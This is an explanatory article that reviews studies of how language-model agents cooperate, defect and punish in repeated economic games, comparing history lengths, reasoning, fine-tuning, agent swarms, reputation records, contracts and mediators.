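To separate the length of the history from its content, Liu and colleagues replaced part of it with invented rounds. The models always saw 80 rounds of the trust game, but only the most recent ones were real. In all the others, both players appeared to have cooperated. The table compares the results with those for ordinary windows:

| Model | Only 2 real rounds shown | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real |
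|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 11% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 13% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 32% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 29% | 45% |

The models cooperated far more when they saw 80 mostly invented rounds than when they saw 80 real ones, so the length of the prompt can't explain the decline. They also cooperated more with the mostly invented history than when they saw only its two real rounds. Hiding old defections therefore accounts for only part of this increase, and the invented good behaviour accounts for the rest.

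An agent that returns cooperation for cooperation should behave roughly this way, because its partner appears to have cooperated 78 times. If the models make a mistake, it is in how they respond to an unfavourable record. They seem to have no reliable way to return to cooperation after a long run of mutual defection, while players who use win-stay, lose-shift do so after one round.

In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers also tried a mixed invented history, in which both players sometimes made the highest claim and sometimes the lowest, roughly in proportion to the models' real play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42% of the time after an entirely cooperative invented history and 3% of the time after a mixed one. The two Llama models cooperated almost 100% of the time after either.

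### Players with different windows

Liu and colleagues also paired copies of the same model and showed each copy a different amount of history. In the trust game, for every model, the copy that saw 2 rounds cooperated more than its partner, which saw 80. The gap ranged from 10 percentage points for Mistral-7B to 28 for Llama-4-Scout-17B. Some of this gap may come from the two roles in the game, which have different payoffs, because the paper reports only one way of assigning the history lengths to the roles.

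The public goods game avoids this problem because all three players have the same role. When one copy of GPT-OSS-20B saw 2 rounds and the other two saw 80, the first contributed 38% of the time and the others 5%. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 71% and 49%. The copies of Llama-4-Scout-17B all contributed about 90% of the time.

The paper describes distrust as spreading from players with long windows to the rest of the group. This fits GPT-OSS-20B, whose groups contributed 47% of the time when everyone had a short window, 28% when one player had a long one and 16% when two did. It doesn't fit Llama-4-Scout-17B, whose contribution rate rose from 83% to 89% and then 90% in the same three cases, before dropping to 46% when everyone had a long window. The last figure varied widely between runs, so three runs are too few to tell whether mixed groups do better.

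Both groups of models had enough memory to punish, so equilibrium theory doesn't predict a particular result here. The experiment therefore shows how the models tend to behave, not whether memory gives them an advantage.

### Cooperation without reasoning, and without threats

Cooperation often stayed higher when Liu and colleagues asked models for a choice without written reasoning. The largest difference was in the trust game with 80 rounds of history, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round without reasoning but only 7% of the time with it. The researchers think reasoning lets models list old defections and justify retaliation.

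However, they highlight the game in which reasoning harmed each model most, and the full results are less uniform. Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public good 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it. At a window of 3 rounds, it contributed 79% of the time without reasoning, although it never contributed at any other window. The paper doesn't explain this jump. Several other models also behaved unusually at 3 rounds in this condition, so these runs may have differed from the rest in some other way.

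With a window of zero, models saw no past rounds, yet five of them cooperated at least 99.9% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning. Nobody could punish a defection in this setting, so their cooperation can't have depended on a threat of punishment. A habit of cooperating explains it better, and the same habit may account for some of the high cooperation rates at longer windows.

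With reasoning, the same five models cooperated much less when they saw no history. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate was 3% with no history and 100% with one round of history. We would expect this pattern from agents that understand that cooperation needs a threat, but agents that merely copy a cooperative history would also produce it.

Liu and colleagues then tried to change how a model reasons. They collected reasoning from public goods games, selected about 1,750 examples that looked ahead to future rounds, and trained Mistral-7B on them. With 80 rounds of history, the trained model cooperated far more, even in the three games that were not part of its training:

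| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Public goods | 50% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 17% | 96% |
| Trust game | 35% | 100% |

The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98% of them ended in a contribution. The model may therefore have learned simply to cooperate. It also succeeded in games with different labels for the cooperative action, so it is unlikely to have only memorised a label. However, a general habit of cooperating would carry over to those games just as well as foresight would.

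A model that looks ahead should punish a partner that keeps defecting, while one that has learned only to cooperate would keep cooperating and be exploited. The researchers tested the trained model only against copies of itself, which almost never defected, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### A crowd with short memories

Hishiki and colleagues found an even sharper decline in a group of 100 agents run by Google's commercial model Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents move around a plane and play the prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. Each payoff is 2 lower than in the running game, and payoffs shrink with distance. Each agent sees its neighbours' current choices and its last 0 to 3 encounters with each of them. It keeps this history even if a neighbour moves away and comes back.

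Most of the agents also had personalities, in the form of random scores for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. In a second version, the researchers left these out:

| Past encounters shown | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 0.834 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 0.509 |

The agents with personalities formed large, stable groups of cooperators when they saw no past encounters. With one encounter, such groups repeatedly formed and collapsed. With three, almost all of them defected and kept away from the others. The average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 to 2.5.

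Even with a memory of zero, these agents can respond to recent defections, because a neighbour's current choice is also the last one it made. This may be why the group could cooperate at a setting where most of Liu and colleagues' models rarely cooperated when they reasoned first.

The rules of this game may also make longer memories more harmful. An agent makes a single choice for all its neighbours, so it can't defect against a culprit without also defecting against the others, which gives them a reason to retaliate. The program also reverses 3% of choices at random, so an agent with 17 cooperative neighbours would see at least one accidental defection in about 40% of steps. The more defections an agent remembers, the more often it has a reason to defect against the whole group.

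Moving away allows a more precise punishment, much like refusing to deal with someone who has a bad record. But after the subtraction, mutual defection is worth −1 to each player, while an agent with no neighbours gets 0, so once most agents defect, even one with no wish to punish anybody does better alone. The agents may therefore have ended up scattered because they responded sensibly to the payoffs, as well as because they distrusted each other.

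Personalities appear to matter because they make the group less uniform. More agreeable agents cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.55, and more neurotic ones cooperated less. Hishiki and colleagues think that the agents most inclined to defect start the distrust, and longer memories then help it spread. Without personalities, the model's own tendency to cooperate keeps the upper hand for longer. The comparison is based on ten runs with personalities and three without.

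The researchers also scored the tone of what agents wrote about the past, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive. The average fell from 0.60 with no past encounters to −0.24 with three. A similar decline, from 0.49 to −0.09, already appeared in the first 30 steps. They conclude that the model tends to interpret a longer history more negatively, whatever the state of the group.

But about half the agents start as defectors, so even the earliest histories contain many real defections, and agents with longer memories continue to see them. Replacing the histories, as Liu and colleagues did, would test this claim better. The result also comes from only one model, because the revised paper omits earlier experiments with Gemma 3 4B until the researchers have validated them further.

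### Do the models punish?

High cooperation rates don't prove that the threat of punishment sustains cooperation, just as high prices didn't prove that such a threat sustained them among the pricing algorithms. Neither the window experiments nor the swarm study forced an agent to deviate to see how the others would react. Both measured how models behave, mainly against copies of themselves, so they can't establish that the models' strategies form an equilibrium.

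Other experiments suggest that some models retaliate harshly. According to Hishiki and colleagues, Elif Akata and colleagues found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) that GPT-4 always defected after its opponent had defected once, as a grim trigger strategy does. Liu and colleagues note that such earlier experiments typically lasted ten rounds or fewer. A model can easily see the whole history of a game that short, so the original defection stays in view.

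Unforgiving play can deter defections, but it lowers payoffs if players make mistakes. Not all models play this way. Nicoló Fontana and colleagues found that some earlier language models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A forgiving model is better at recovering from mistakes but may be easier to exploit. Because models differ in this way, it is risky to generalize from one language model to others.

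The models' age matters for the same reason. Liu and colleagues used open models with at most 120 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but varied the window only from 2 to 4 rounds and only in the prisoner's dilemma. There, the window's length made little difference to cooperation between fixed partners. This agrees with the near-perfect cooperation of five open models in that game, but it doesn't show what the newer models would do with a window of 80 rounds or in a less familiar game. None of these experiments includes the strongest models available in October 2026.

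### Summaries and notes

In principle, a model with a short window could still cooperate if a short note carried the important facts forward. For grim trigger, the note would only need to record whether anyone has defected. To punish for ten rounds and then forgive, players could also record how many rounds of punishment remain.

Such a note could also prevent some of the damage caused by long histories. A model given the note "one defection, already punished" has less reason to retaliate than one given a record of the defection and every round of punishment after it. Liu and colleagues suggest summaries and selective forgetting as remedies but leave testing them to future work. Hishiki and colleagues also plan to replace their lists of encounters with written impressions of other agents.

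Notes may not help. A summary that describes another player as untrustworthy could preserve distrust long after the defections would have left the window. Players also write their own notes instead of sharing one history. If one player records a defection as an accident and the other records it as a betrayal, they may disagree about whether punishment is over, and later calls to the model can't check the original moves.

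### Records that follow an agent to new partners

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied records of past behavior in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, which first appeared in 2024. Tewolde and colleagues explain that the models played a donor game, in which one agent can give something up to help another. The models saw what their partner had done in the last round, along with similar information about the partner's earlier partners. Each model played only against copies of itself.

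Tewolde and colleagues instead let six models play against one another, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. They used the same four types of games as Liu and colleagues and told each model to maximise its own points. In some games the models kept the same partners, and in others they met new ones every round. The models saw the outcomes of the last three rounds and were told there was an 80% chance of another round.

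Theory suggests that a limited view of the past is enough for agents to cooperate, at least with a fixed partner in the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs there are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a defector gains 1 and then loses 1 in each round of mutual defection. At a discount factor of 0.8, two rounds of punishment bring a total loss of 1.44, which is more than the gain. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that players can sustain cooperation with changing partners if the records are long enough.

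The table shows the average payoffs across all four games, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| What the models can use | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they play once | 0.07 |
| The last three rounds with the same partners | 0.59 |
| A new partner's last three rounds | 0.32 |
| A new partner's last three rounds, and those of its earlier partners | 0.23 |

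Repeated play with the same partners helped much more than records did. One reason may be that a few uncooperative agents can affect everybody when partners keep changing. The models also expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their decisions when they relied on records, and they hardly ever mentioned reciprocity.

The difference between the last two rows is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it could be due to chance. The last row is still surprising, because information about a partner's earlier partners should help agents recognise a justified punishment. Tewolde and colleagues think the extra information, or the way they presented it, may have done more harm than good.

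The models punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time when a new partner had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. If a clean record earns less cooperation than no record, agents have little reason to build one. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because agents lack a record only in the first round, before any defections have made the models less cooperative.

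In the prisoner's dilemma, records worked better when they covered fewer rounds. They also worked better when the game was less likely to continue, which is odd because a shorter future should make a good reputation less valuable. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly, but this wouldn't explain the second result.

Two other arrangements produced more cooperation without any history. The average payoff was 0.80 when models could sign binding contracts to pay each other for particular actions, and 0.70 when they could let a mediator choose for them. The mediator might, for example, cooperate if every model had handed over its choice and defect otherwise. Unlike reciprocal punishment, both arrangements need something to enforce the agreement.

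Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. With fixed partners, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99. This is better evidence about incentives than cooperation between copies is, because it suggests users wouldn't gain much by replacing a cooperative model with a less cooperative one from the same group. But the simulation only changes how common the six models are, so it can't introduce an agent designed to exploit them. The researchers also couldn't apply it to the games with changing partners, where a model's payoff depends on the whole group.
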